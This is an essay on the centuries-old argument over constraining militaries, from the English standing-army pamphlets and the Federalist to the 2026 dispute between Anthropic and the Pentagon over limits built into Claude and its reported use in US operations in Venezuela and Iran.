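# Should militaries be tied down? The historical arguments and their application to frontier AI

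## What limiting a military means, and why AI has revived the argument

A society that wants protection from its enemies has to arm some of its own people, who could then use those arms to take it over. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. A weak army may lose the next war, but the generals of an army strong enough to win may then seize power, and politicians would have no other army to stop them.

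The political scientist Peter Feaver (1996), in *The Civil-military Problematique*, described the task as reconciling two demands. The military must be "strong enough to do anything the civilians ask them to" and subordinate enough to do only what civilians authorise. Revisiting that article in *Right or Wrong?*, Feaver (2025) added that the force should be "properly sized" as well as obedient. A good deal of the quarrel is between people who would focus on the military's size and people who would focus on its obedience. Some scholars doubt that the two demands conflict as much as they seem to. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, built a formal model in which a strong foreign enemy makes officers more loyal.

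The argument over whether to limit militaries is more than three centuries old. It came back in 2026, when the United States went to war with Iran, reportedly with the help of an AI model that a private company had trained to refuse certain tasks.

### Three kinds of limit, and who sets them

A capability limit is a rule on what a force may have, such as how many troops or which weapons. For example, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the battleship tonnage of five navies. A command limit is a rule on who may order a force to act and whose consent that person needs. The US Constitution sets one by making the president commander in chief but leaving Congress the power to declare war and to raise, support and make rules for the forces (Rosa Brooks, *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, 2025). A use limit is a rule on where or for what purpose a force may use what it has. The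 Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, for instance, keeps the US Army out of domestic law enforcement unless the Constitution or Congress has expressly allowed it.

These limits differ in their drawbacks and in what they depend on. An army without tanks cannot use them against parliament, even if its officers want to, but it also cannot use them to defend the border. The guardianship dilemma is therefore most acute for capability limits. A ban on policing citizens doesn't weaken border defence, but it works only while soldiers obey it or somebody can make them, and officers determined to seize the capital are unlikely to be stopped by a statute. Command limits slow the military down because consent takes time to get, and they also depend on officers who will check who signed the order.

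Several different actors can impose any of these limits. The grid below gives an example for each combination of limit and actor. Some are real practices, and others are hypothetical.

| Who sets it | Capability limit | Command limit | Use limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Abolishes the permanent army | Gives the legislature the power to declare war | Renounces wars of aggression |
| Legislature | Pays for a fixed number of troops | Demands a vote before troops go abroad | Forbids soldiers to do police work |
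| Court | Blocks an unlawful weapons purchase | Rules that an order needed the legislature's consent | Halts a deployment in a city |
| Treaty | Caps warheads | Requires an ally's consent before a strike | Bans the use of poison gas |
| Supplier | Declines to sell its best product | Insists on approving each new mission | Writes forbidden purposes into the contract |
| The weapon's design | Gives a missile a short range | Keeps a warhead inert until someone enters a code | Makes software refuse some tasks |

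Limits built into a weapon's design are easy to overlook, though they can matter more than written ones. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives two examples in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026). Stuxnet, a cyber weapon aimed at Iranian centrifuges, spread to computers in 150 countries, but built-in safeguards kept it from doing damage there. The Russian worm NotPetya had no such safeguards, and in 2017 it spread beyond Ukraine and caused about $10 billion of damage.

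With AI, a supplier can write a use limit into the contract and also build it into the product. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does both. A US appeals court noted that Anthropic, by its own admission, "encodes restrictions into Claude", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A general can breach a contract and leave the legal dispute for later, but it is harder to override a model's training in the middle of an operation, which is much of what worries the Pentagon.

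People who say "constrain the military" often mean different cells of this grid. Alexander Hamilton's view was about capability. According to the summary of Federalist No. 8 in Fandom's *Civilian control of the military*, he wanted a union strong enough, behind a navy, to do without a large standing army (a permanent, paid force kept up in peacetime). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants two limits on use, one on mass domestic surveillance and one on fully autonomous weapons, and he supports lethal US operations that stay within them. Scharre wants the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, but with rules, mostly so that the weapons work as intended.

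The Pentagon demands that suppliers accept "any lawful use", a contract term that lets the military use their AI for anything the law permits. The term leaves the limits set by legislatures and courts in place but removes those set by the supplier. Someone who wants a tightly constrained military could still accept it if they trust Congress and distrust technology companies, but not if they think the law is years behind the technology.

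### The army against the government, and the government against the people

Two fears drive the demand for limits. One is that the army will act against the government. The obvious form is a coup, but Jack Paine points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that a dictator's army can also be disloyal by standing aside while a rebellion or popular uprising brings him down. The other fear is that officers will obey a government that orders them to act against the people.

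A remedy for one danger can worsen the other. Soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd are disloyal by the first standard, but by the second they may be the crowd's last protection.

Civilian control, under which elected or appointed civilians, rather than officers, decide whether and how to use armed force, addresses only the first danger. Samuel Huntington, whose book *The Soldier and the State* (1957) helped found the study of civil-military relations, wrote that a professional officer corps "stands ready to carry out the wishes of any civilian group" with legitimate authority in the state. The passage appears in FPRI's *What Military Officers Need to Know About Civil-Military Relations* (2013). Huntington meant this as a recommendation, but it is less reassuring to readers who fear what the civilian group might order.

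Brooks shows how separate the dangers can be in a working democracy. In the first two months of his second term, President Trump fired the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, several other senior commanders and the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. "At the moment, the civilians are most assuredly controlling the military," she writes. That same year, Trump sent National Guard troops and Marines to Los Angeles in support of his immigration policy, sent Guard troops to Washington, D.C., citing crime, and threatened to send them to Chicago and Baltimore. Brooks notes that the legality of these deployments is hotly contested. A defender can reply that an elected president giving orders to soldiers is democratic control. That may be so, but "civilian control" describes only who is in charge, and the orders could still threaten the public.

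Dividing control among civilian institutions partly solves this problem. FPRI asks whether civilian control means control by the president and the secretary of defense alone or also by the legislature. In an interview with Good Authority, Feaver argued that the US Constitution deliberately spreads civilian authority over the military across institutions. A president who needs Congress's money and consent has less freedom to turn troops on citizens, but only as long as Congress is willing to refuse him.

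Brooks also doubts that soldiers are still the right people to watch. Civil-military scholarship assumes that only the armed forces hold the tools of mass coercion. But she lists cyber attacks, disinformation and artificial intelligence among the newer tools, which companies and individuals can use as well as states.

### What frontier AI does for armed forces

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2026, these are the models behind products such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A frontier model that drafts a list of targets for an officer to approve is not an autonomous weapon, and an autonomous weapon can run on much simpler software. But an officer's approval does not guarantee that the officer understands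 the system. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft with humans in the loop both times, and Scharre partly blames automation that its operators did not understand.

The first widely reported combat use of a frontier model is also the least clear. US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. The following month the *Wall Street Journal* reported, from unnamed sources, that they had used Claude in the operation, through Anthropic's partnership with the data company Palantir. Reuters could not immediately verify this (*US used Anthropic’s AI model Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*, The Straits Times). What Claude did there is unknown, and TRT World's *US military used Anthropic's Claude AI in Maduro abduction raid* noted that its abilities range from analysing PDFs to guiding drones. Anthropic declined to comment.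 According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), however, it later put press reports in a court record that identify the Maduro raid as the operation it had raised concerns about. Some use of Claude therefore looks likely.

More is on the record about Iran, which the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026. US Air Force Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan collects the official claims in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said that AI had cut processes from hours or days to seconds. Lieutenant General Michael Conley of Air Force Special Operations Command said that a threat warning now reaches a cockpit in two or three seconds instead of twenty or thirty minutes. A Central Command spokesman told Manson (2026), for Bloomberg's *US military relying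 on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*, that AI does the first screening of incoming data and human analysts concentrate on higher-level analysis and verification. He would not name the tools.

Unnamed people told Bloomberg that Claude was running inside the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that draws on more than 150 sources of data. According to the *Washington Post*'s sources, relayed in News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), Maven and Claude generated hundreds of possible targets before the attack, gave exact coordinates and ranked them by importance, and the system analysed the result after each strike. The *Guardian* reported that Maven also recommends a weapon for each target, taking account of stocks and past performance, and uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude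 for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, which brings these reports together, attributes the weapon recommendations and legal evaluations to Palantir's system and not to Claude in particular.

US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first twenty-four hours and more than 13,000 in thirty-eight days. Those totals also depended on aircraft, munitions and planning, so they are poor evidence of what the software added. They are even weaker evidence that the campaign succeeded. By July, according to Axios's sources, Cooper was telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking US forces in the region in late November, O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

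On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in the city of Minab. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Press reports attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon has not released the findings of its inquiry, so outsiders cannot tell how much the software contributed. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, thinks the choice between human and machine matters less than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". In his experience, unchallenged false assumptions were killing civilians before AI, and AI can speed up such errors.

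Cyber operations are the least visible use. RedState reports that Anthropic permits the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations, foreign-intelligence analysis and weapons development, but this permission doesn't show that the military has done so.

Accounts conflict even on when the Pentagon stopped using Claude. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on the record in September that all the Maven work had moved to other models months earlier. His statement confirmed that Maven had depended on Anthropic, but not for what. *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, from the Polish broadcaster TVN24, cites the BBC's unnamed sources as saying that Claude was used in military operations against Iran until the week before the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Claude.

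### A weapon that the state did not order

Governments built the first atomic bombs themselves, and private firms build fighter jets to government specifications. Frontier AI was developed by companies that sell to almost anyone, and the armed forces later became customers too. In July 2025 the Pentagon turned to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI for help with national security work, as Albon (2025) reports in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. A year later, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that two more commercial products had joined the department's general AI site. The military version of a product can be worse than the one sold to the public. One US official told Vincent that work that would take four hours on government systems took twenty minutes with Claude at home.

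A military's enemies can also be customers of AI companies. Anthropic has disclosed that an Iran-linked adversary used Claude to try to target US naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* (2026).

*The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025) offers a theory of why states find it difficult to control military AI. Governments depend on private experts, and they get the best technology by leaving those experts alone, but then have little say over it. Tighter control gives officials more say but loses some of the experts' competence. Fast technical change encourages governments to intervene less, while rivalry with other powers encourages them to take more control. When both pressures are strong, the theory predicts "hard regulation", meaning strict rules, close oversight and sanctions.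 The paper tests the theory only on autonomous weapons in the United States, so applying it elsewhere requires some caution.

Events in 2026 look much like the prediction. When Anthropic refused to accept terms allowing any lawful use, the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk, which bars a supplier's products from specified defence systems and contracts. Two federal courts have since ruled in opposite directions under two different statutes (The National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, 2026).

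The old dilemma had two parties, the people with the weapons and the people with the authority. A supplier that can change what a weapon will do adds a third. Amodei is a civilian, but nobody elected or appointed him to decide how the country uses force, so his restrictions are not civilian control in the usual sense. They may still protect the public against the second danger, in which the government turns its forces on the people. Whether the restrictions are a safeguard or a usurpation depends heavily on which danger one fears more.

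People have long given three broad answers. Some would limit the military because they think a powerful one endangers liberty at home even when it wins abroad. The political scientist Neta Crawford makes a current version of this case, arguing that high military mobilisation in peacetime can wear away the trust and tolerance on which democracy depends. Others would leave the military free to be strong because they think weakness is the greater danger and an enemy will not observe the limits a society places on itself. A third group would keep the military strong and rely on civilian command to control it, because they think who gives the orders matters more than how much the military can do.

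## The case for tying militaries down: armies as a danger to liberty

In the autumn of 1697, England had just finished eight years of war with France. King William III expected the fighting to resume and wanted to keep his army of at least 87,000 experienced soldiers. Two months before Parliament debated the matter, the pamphleteers John Trenchard and Walter Moyle published *An Argument*, whose full title calls a standing army "inconsistent with a free government". *Writings on Standing Armies* (Womersley, 2020) reprints the pamphlet with the replies it provoked and describes the odd alliance behind it. Tories and radical Whigs agreed on little except their dislike of soldiers. The Tories hated the army that had made Oliver Cromwell ruler of England, and the Whigs hated the one that had served James II.

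In 1698 the Scottish politician Andrew Fletcher published a longer version of the case in *A Discourse of Government With Relation to Militias*. Ninety years later a New Yorker who signed himself "Brutus" used the same case against the proposed US Constitution. These writers wanted a drastic capability limit, with no permanent army, or almost none, in peacetime.

### From human nature to disbanding the army

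The argument starts from a low view of people in power. Trenchard and Moyle wrote that most men do as much mischief as they can, and they proposed to handle them like children and madmen, by taking away their weapons. They had no complaint about William himself, whom they flattered at length. But because he would die, they would not trust him with any power they did not want his successors to have.

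Fletcher thought an able king was more dangerous than a weak one, because an able king is more likely to get an army established, and the army will then persist under any ruler. He also held that a government is already a tyranny if nothing in its constitution would stop the ruler from acting like a tyrant, even if he never does. By that definition, good behaviour by the king and his soldiers is never an argument for the army.

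Brutus turned the same suspicion into a rule for drafting constitutions. In *Brutus 8*, he took it as an axiom that people should never authorise their rulers to do something that would harm the people if done. In *Brutus 9*, he pointed out that the framers had already accepted this rule elsewhere. Their draft forbade Congress to declare a named person guilty of a crime by statute, and it let the government suspend habeas corpus (a prisoner's right to have a court review the detention) only during rebellion or invasion. He saw no reason to treat armies more leniently.

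Fletcher used a history of Europe to explain whom soldiers serve. For about eleven hundred years, he wrote, kings had no standing armies. Barons held land from the king, vassals held land from the barons, and both owed military service for it, so a king had few troops with which to crush his barons. Around 1500, printing, the compass and the revival of learning brought expensive new tastes. Barons ran into debt and began taking money from their vassals in place of service. Kings hired soldiers to replace the vassals, and gunpowder, which turned wars into long sieges, gave kings a reason to keep permanent garrisons. The hired soldiers depended on the king for pay and promotion. They usually had no other trade, so they also had an interest in the army never being disbanded.

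Military law made the dependence worse. Brutus quoted the British MP William Pulteney, who said that punishment in the army was so quick and severe that an officer ordered to drag his own father out of the House of Commons would have to obey.

Trenchard and Moyle argued that Parliament's control of money was not a sufficient safeguard, because an army can raise money as surely as money can raise an army. The king could stop paying interest on the public debt, as Charles II had done in 1672, and keep nearly three million pounds a year. Fletcher similarly argued that the man with the weapon is master of the other man's purse.

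This is in slight tension with the claim that soldiers follow their paymaster. If they do, an army that Parliament pays should obey Parliament. But if soldiers can simply take the money, control of the army depends on whom they will follow while taking it. *Brutus 10* handles the point better by treating a coup and a government's misuse of its army as separate dangers, with a coup at least as great and perhaps greater.

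The next premise is that citizens could not fight back. William's supporters warned that without regular troops, ten or fifteen thousand Frenchmen might overrun England. Trenchard and Moyle replied that, if so, the same number of English soldiers could do it too, and more easily, with the king's authority behind them. They noted that Cromwell had left behind only 17,000 men, that two thousand had been enough to suppress the Duke of Monmouth's rebellion in 1685, and that Julius Caesar had taken Rome with five thousand. England had few fortified towns, and only the king could call out the militia, so they expected any rising to fail within days.

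The comparison with the French assumes that English soldiers would attack English people as readily as foreign soldiers would. James II had found out that this was far from certain.

The opponents of a standing army wanted the country defended by the navy and a reformed militia of 60,000 men, a third of them always in training. Landowners would command the militia, since they were unlikely to overthrow the laws that protected their own estates. Fletcher wanted the communities that sent the men to pay them and choose their officers. To show that amateurs could fight, he cited the battle of Naseby in 1645, where by his account London apprentices with two months' service beat a royal army that had over a thousand officers with foreign experience. Fletcher thought the two sides were equal in number, but modern historians give Parliament a large advantage. More seriously for his argument, the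 winners were the New Model Army, a paid, full-time force that expelled Parliament eight years later.

A militia of property owners is also safer for some people than for others. In Manchester in 1819, part-time cavalry recruited largely from local businessmen and tradesmen rode into a crowd that had gathered to demand the vote. Regular cavalry followed, and together they killed about eighteen people. The part-timers had a strong stake in the existing order, as Trenchard and Moyle had recommended, while most of the crowd could not vote.

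### The armies they had in mind

On 20 April 1653 Cromwell dissolved what was left of the Parliament that had fought Charles I. Womersley's notes record that musketeers cleared the chamber and that Cromwell took the mace, the symbol of the Commons' authority, and the papers on the table. Parliament had raised and paid this army itself. Trenchard and Moyle conceded that the army had as much virtue and public spirit as any since, and they thought this made its example a stronger warning.

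But 1653 is weaker evidence about peacetime armies than they supposed. England had been through a civil war and executed its king. The army had purged the Commons in 1648, and the remaining members had sat for years without a general election. Soldiers ended a constitution that had already broken down, so we can learn less from it about what they would do to a working one.

James II is the better example of the danger from above. In 1685 the Devonshire militia deserted or ran from Monmouth's rebels, and James's smaller professional army destroyed them at Sedgemoor. James kept and enlarged the army afterwards, and gave commissions to Catholics in defiance of the law. When William landed in November 1688 with about 14,000 men, many of James's officers changed sides, and James fled.

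James II's fall in 1688 can be read as proof that a king cannot buy an army's loyalty, or as a lucky escape. Trenchard and Moyle called it next to a miracle and believed that James could have had absolute power if he had left religion alone. Fletcher noticed that James, who had lost the affection of the country and of many of his own troops, still fell only when a foreign army arrived. Both readings fit the facts. The soldiers' consciences mattered, but the king's religion was mainly what troubled them, and a Protestant tyrant might have kept their loyalty.

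The American case is the Newburgh affair of March 1783. The war with Britain was nearly over, and the Continental Army, camped near Newburgh in New York, had gone unpaid for months because Congress had no power to tax. An anonymous address urged the officers not to lay down their arms until the country did them justice. Brutus, writing five years later, said it struck them "like an electric shock". George Washington came to their meeting and spoke against the plan. As he fumbled for his spectacles, he remarked that he had gone grey in their service and was now going blind, and the officers backed down. Brutus believed that if Washington and a few other senior officers had supported the plan, the army would have refused to disband and imposed a constitution by force.

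Historians still disagree about how close it came. Some think politicians who wanted a national tax encouraged the unrest to frighten Congress, and Brutus hinted at something similar. The affair also complicates his case, since those officers were dangerous partly because their government was too weak to pay them, and the Constitution he opposed gave Congress the power to raise the money through taxes.

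### What the law did instead

None of these writers got what he wanted. England and the United States adopted rules that let an army exist but made it depend on a legislature's repeated consent. They later added some rules on what soldiers may do at home.

The English Bill of Rights of 1689 made it illegal to keep a standing army within the kingdom in peacetime without Parliament's consent. The Mutiny Acts gave Parliament a way to enforce this. After some troops mutinied in 1689 when ordered to Holland, Parliament allowed courts-martial to punish mutiny and desertion, but only for a few months. It then renewed the power, usually a year at a time. If Parliament declined to renew it, officers would have no legal means of holding a peacetime army together, since under ordinary law a soldier who deserted had done little worse than break a contract. Under a modern version of this arrangement,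 Parliament must pass a new Armed Forces Act every five years.

Parliament also used its control over the size of the army. Soon after the pamphlets appeared, it made William disband most of his army, and by 1699 it had cut the force in England to 7,000 men. It made him give up his Dutch guards as well, although he begged the Commons to let him keep them.

The US Constitution forbids Congress from funding armies for more than two years at a time. Since voters elect a new House every two years, no House can commit its successor to paying for an army. The Constitution sets no such limit for the navy, in line with the English view that ships are little use for oppressing people inland.

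Brutus wanted much more. His draft clause allowed troops only to guard arsenals and frontier posts or to meet a threatened attack, and in peacetime it required two-thirds of both houses to agree. The Articles of Confederation, which the Constitution replaced, had required the consent of nine of the thirteen states, and he promised to drop his objection on this point if the new government accepted the same restriction. George Mason and other opponents of the Constitution tried and failed to add a two-thirds rule by amendment, according to Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2016), and a simple majority has been enough ever since.

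The Third Amendment, ratified in 1791, limits how the government can use its army. It forbids the government to lodge soldiers in private homes in peacetime without the owner's consent, and in wartime except as the law prescribes. This protects households and also forces the government to pay for barracks, so the cost of an army appears in a budget that Congress has to approve. Few lawsuits invoke the amendment. In the best-known case, New York had housed National Guard members in the living quarters of striking prison guards, and a federal appeals court held in 1982 that Guard members count as soldiers under the amendment.

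The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 has a less respectable history. A posse comitatus is the group of people a sheriff may summon to help enforce the law, and federal marshals had been summoning soldiers. The Act made it a crime to use soldiers this way without express authority. Its sponsors repeated the old argument that armies endanger liberty, some of them sincerely.

But the soldiers they mainly complained about had been in the South since the Civil War, protecting Black citizens and guarding polling places against white terrorism. Most of that protection had ended the year before, and the Act helped keep it from coming back. Trenchard pictured a ruler using an army against the people, but in the South of the 1870s neighbours and state governments threatened many people's liberty, and federal troops had been one of the few forces willing to oppose them.

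The Posse Comitatus Act has wide exceptions. The Insurrection Act lets a president use troops against rebellion or when states fail to protect constitutional rights, and Dwight Eisenhower used it in 1957 to send paratroopers to escort nine Black pupils into a school in Little Rock. The Posse Comitatus Act also doesn't cover National Guard units under a governor's command, and the military may lend equipment to the police and share information with them. Prosecutions are very rare, so in practice the Act works through the caution of military lawyers and through lawsuits that seek to stop a deployment.

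### Soldiers who watched and soldiers who patrolled

None of these rules stopped the US Army from spying on Americans in the 1960s. Officials wanted warning of riots that troops might have to put down, but the Army came to gather information on civil rights groups, opponents of the Vietnam War and people who had merely attended a meeting. In January 1970 Christopher Pyle, a former captain in Army intelligence, disclosed in the *Washington Monthly* that about a thousand plainclothes agents were doing the spying.

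A Senate committee under Frank Church investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976. It estimated that the Army had opened files on 100,000 Americans between the mid-1960s and 1971. It also found that the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, had obtained millions of private telegrams from three telegraph companies over nearly thirty years.

This supports the old suspicion of unchecked power, but it fits the rest of the argument badly. The Army's size had little to do with it, since the programme used only a thousand agents in a force of over a million. (With AI, such surveillance may take far fewer people still.) Congress's control of the money did not help, because most members had never heard of the programme they were funding. The programme ended because of publicity rather than a court ruling. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled five to four, in *Laird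 v. Tatum*, that people who said the surveillance had discouraged them from speaking could not sue without showing a more specific injury.

Congress then addressed the problem with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which required the government to get an order from a special court before wiretapping people in the United States for foreign intelligence. The law mattered, but it depended on officials using the court. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush had the NSA bypass the court to intercept some Americans' international communications, and the public did not find out until December 2005.

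The troop deployments of 2025 tested the rules on policing more directly. In September a federal judge, Charles Breyer, ruled that the government had broken the Posse Comitatus Act in Los Angeles by using soldiers for crowd control and traffic blockades. The government appealed.

The case that reached the Supreme Court came from Chicago, where Trump wanted several hundred National Guard troops to support immigration enforcement. The Guard is a part-time state force that a president can take under federal command in certain conditions. Trump relied on the condition that the president be "unable with the regular forces" to execute federal law (Goldsmith 2025, *Thoughts on the Interim Order in Trump v. Illinois*). A trial judge blocked the deployment. The appeals court let Trump take command of the troops but not deploy them, as the ACLU recounts.

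On 23 December 2025 the Supreme Court left the ban in place by six votes to three, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Rejects Trump Use of National Guard in Chicago* (2025). The government had argued that "regular forces" included civilian law enforcement, so the president could call up the Guard when federal agents were overstretched. The Court thought the phrase probably meant the regular military. On that reading, a president can rely on the military's inability to execute the laws only where the military could lawfully execute them. Because of the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, such situations are "exceptional", in the words of the order quoted by The Washington Times (2025). The Act, a statute about the Army, therefore also limited the president's use of the Guard. About a week later Trump said he was withdrawing Guard troops from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland.

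A limit on the use of troops thus led a president to give up on deploying them in a city, at least for the time being. But the ruling was only a three-page interim order on what the law "likely" means. It did not concern the Insurrection Act, which remains available. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed with the outcome for narrower reasons, worried that the majority's reading could push presidents towards using the regular military instead of the Guard. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito said he would not take for granted that the Posse Comitatus Act covers Guard units under federal command, as Talking Points Memo's *Supreme Court Blocks Trump’s National Guard Occupation of Chicago* reports. Even he acknowledged that the country has been wary of using soldiers as police, Law Dork notes. In Washington, D.C., where the president commands the local Guard without needing a governor, an appeals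 court allowed the deployment to continue during the litigation.

### The slavery that did not arrive

Liberty Fund's *Trenchard on the dangers posed by a standing army (1698)* reproduces a passage in which Trenchard predicted that if William's army did not make the English slaves, they would be the only people on earth ever to have escaped in such circumstances. Britain has had a standing army ever since, and no general has used it to take power. No general has taken power in the United States either, though it kept more than two million people on active duty for most of the Cold War. Trenchard did allow that a virtuous prince might not make the attempt, but that exception does not explain Britain's record, because several of its later kings were not virtuous.

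Trenchard and Moyle's method was weak. They listed countries with armies, where they said the people were slaves, and countries without them, where they said the people were free, and looked no further. But countries with dangerous neighbours tended to have both large armies and strong kings, and the danger may have produced both. They also stretched the evidence on Denmark, where the nobles gave up their powers to the king in 1660. They said the nobles would never have yielded if the king had had no army, but Womersley points out that the history they relied on describes nobles who lost their nerve and might have won with a little courage.

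The usual reply, nearly as old as the objection, is that Britain and America stayed free because they tied their armies down. *Article 1, Section 8, Clause 12* (University of Chicago Press) reprints a writer in the American ratification debate who credited the safeguards of 1688 with protecting the English "as yet" from their standing army. But he expected the first enterprising and popular prince to break through them.

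The founders of the argument can't easily claim this success, because they thought such safeguards were close to worthless. Fletcher called it "a pitiful shift" to support an army merely "from year to year", which is roughly what Britain went on to do. Brutus knew about the two-year rule and still described Congress's power to raise armies as unlimited. If the limits worked, Fletcher and Brutus were wrong to insist on abolition, and something like the settlement they rejected was enough. Daniel Defoe had argued in 1698 that an army with Parliament's consent was no threat to free government. This leaves a more modest claim, that an army is dangerous when it can continue to exist without the regular consent of anyone outside it.

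Any of several other facts could explain the absence of coups without the Mutiny Act. The sea let Britain spend its money on ships, as Trenchard and Fletcher both stressed. Both countries were rich and held regular elections, so ambitious people had other ways to gain power. Until 1871 most British cavalry and infantry officers bought their commissions, which filled the officer corps with men of property, the kind of men Trenchard and Moyle had wanted in a militia.

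Countries that had the legal limits without the other advantages would help us tell the explanations apart. Brazil's constitution of 1824 required the legislature to set the size of the army and navy every year, but the army still overthrew the emperor in 1889. So a yearly vote is not enough by itself to prevent a coup, though it might still help. The opposite case, a stable democracy whose army needs no regular consent, is hard to find because nearly all democracies vote on their military budgets every year.

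The Mutiny Act lapsed for about three years after 1698 and nothing terrible happened, which is slight evidence against its importance. But Parliament had just cut the army to a few thousand men, so there was little to fear from it.

The most useful evidence comes from the few occasions when somebody wanted to misuse an army and the record shows why they stopped. In early 1914 Conservative leaders considered using the House of Lords to amend the annual army law so that the government could not send troops to impose Irish home rule on Ulster. They dropped the idea, but they took the law's yearly renewal seriously as a weapon, in this case against an elected government. Chicago in 2025 is a clearer instance of a legal limit changing what a government did. Both cases concern civilians deciding where to send obedient troops. The equivalent for coups would be a plot that officers abandoned because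 of the law or the budget, but in the nearest American example, at Newburgh, George Washington seems to have stopped them.

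## The case against: weakness as the greater danger

The title of Trenchard and Moyle's pamphlet called a standing army inconsistent with a free government. Daniel Defoe answered in 1698 with *An Argument Showing, That a Standing Army, With Consent of Parliament*, which maintained that an army was consistent with a free government if Parliament consented to it. Defoe agreed that a large army could threaten liberty at home. But he thought that an England with no army would have to watch France overrun Flanders and then Holland, and would then face the French without allies.

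Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and Adam Smith made this case in the following century. All three admitted that armies had destroyed free governments, but they thought having no army was even more dangerous.

### An army that needs Parliament

Defoe wrote that a large army might enslave the nation but a small one could not, and that Parliament would never consent to more soldiers than it could control. He had in mind about 6,000 men, roughly the size of the force before 1680, and asked how so few could tell a whole country that they refused to disband.

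Defoe also pointed out an apparent contradiction in his opponents' position. They trusted the militia to beat an invader, yet they feared that a small army could enslave the country. He replied that if the militia could stop the French, it could stop 6,000 English soldiers, and if it could not, England needed an army. This argument is good but not decisive. The king will call out the militia to meet an invasion, which takes months to prepare, but a king who means to seize power will not call it out against himself.

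Defoe also did not believe that an army could take the money it needed by force. He pointed out that Charles I had troops in the field but still had to call a Parliament he hated, because he could not pay his army. James II had the best-disciplined army of any English king and never sent it out to collect taxes. Spain did try to tax the Netherlands by force, he added, and lost the richest part of them.

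Defoe left out Cromwell, whose major-generals levied a ten per cent tax on former royalists from 1655. But Parliament refused to continue the tax in 1657, and Cromwell gave way, so even this exception partly supports Defoe. Defoe did recall that in 1682 militiamen, most of them Londoners, occupied the city's Guildhall so that the Lord Mayor could impose his own choice of sheriff.

His weakest argument is that nothing done lawfully under a free government can be inconsistent with free government. By that reasoning, a country would still be free after its parliament passed a law abolishing elections.

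By 1702, three years after Parliament finished cutting the army, England was at war with France again. Some historians think the cuts encouraged Louis XIV to take the risks that led to war. But Parliament then paid for a new army, which helped win the battle of Blenheim in 1704, so even if the cuts made war more likely, they didn't cause England to lose it.

### Who can say how many soldiers are enough?

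Hamilton and Madison wrote most of the *Federalist* essays, which appeared under the name "Publius" in 1787 and 1788 to win support for the US Constitution. Fear of a standing army was so common that Publius devoted six essays to answering it, by the University of Louisville's count.

Hamilton, in *The Federalist 23*, starts from the principle that whoever has a duty must also have the means to carry it out. Since nobody can foresee every danger a nation will face, he argues, nobody can say in advance what means will be enough. He concludes that a constitution should put no limit on the power to raise, direct and pay for armed forces, and that people who distrust the government holding this power should demand a better-designed government.

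But uncertainty is also a reason to limit armies, since nobody in 1787 could foresee what a future president might do with a large one. Hamilton's reasoning also works best against rigid limits. The clause Brutus drafted was somewhat flexible. It let Congress raise an army against a threatened attack if two-thirds of both houses agreed. Against that proposal, Hamilton would have to add that a stubborn minority would block troops in a real emergency.

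Hamilton also raised practical objections to a ban in *The Federalist 25*. If the constitution forbids "keeping up" an army in peacetime, it is unclear whether an army breaks the rule after a week, a month or a year. If the army may stay as long as danger lasts, the government will decide when the danger is over. A ban on raising troops at all would be clearer but worse: "We must receive the blow before we could even prepare to return it."

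Hamilton expected governments to break bans on peacetime armies when they had to, and he thought each breach would make the next one easier. His example was Pennsylvania, whose bill of rights said that standing armies ought not to be kept up in peacetime. The state had just decided to raise troops anyway because of disorder in one or two counties. But Pennsylvania is a poor test of a firm ban, since Hamilton called its clause "rather a caution than a prohibition" in *The Federalist 24*.

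Japan is a better test. Its 1947 constitution says it will never maintain land, sea or air forces, yet its Self-Defense Forces now have more than 200,000 members. Hamilton was right that such a rule would give way, but the wider damage he predicted is harder to find. Japan has held free elections throughout, and for decades the rule, though stretched, still helped keep its troops out of foreign wars.

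Hamilton still supported some limits. In *The Federalist 26*, he defended the two-year limit on army funding because it would force a public debate in which the opposition party would have every reason to sound the alarm. He argued that an army big enough to threaten the country would take years to build, so anyone plotting to create one would have to keep the scheme going through several elections. But he admitted that a real war might require an army large enough to endanger liberty, and for that he saw "neither preventative nor cure".

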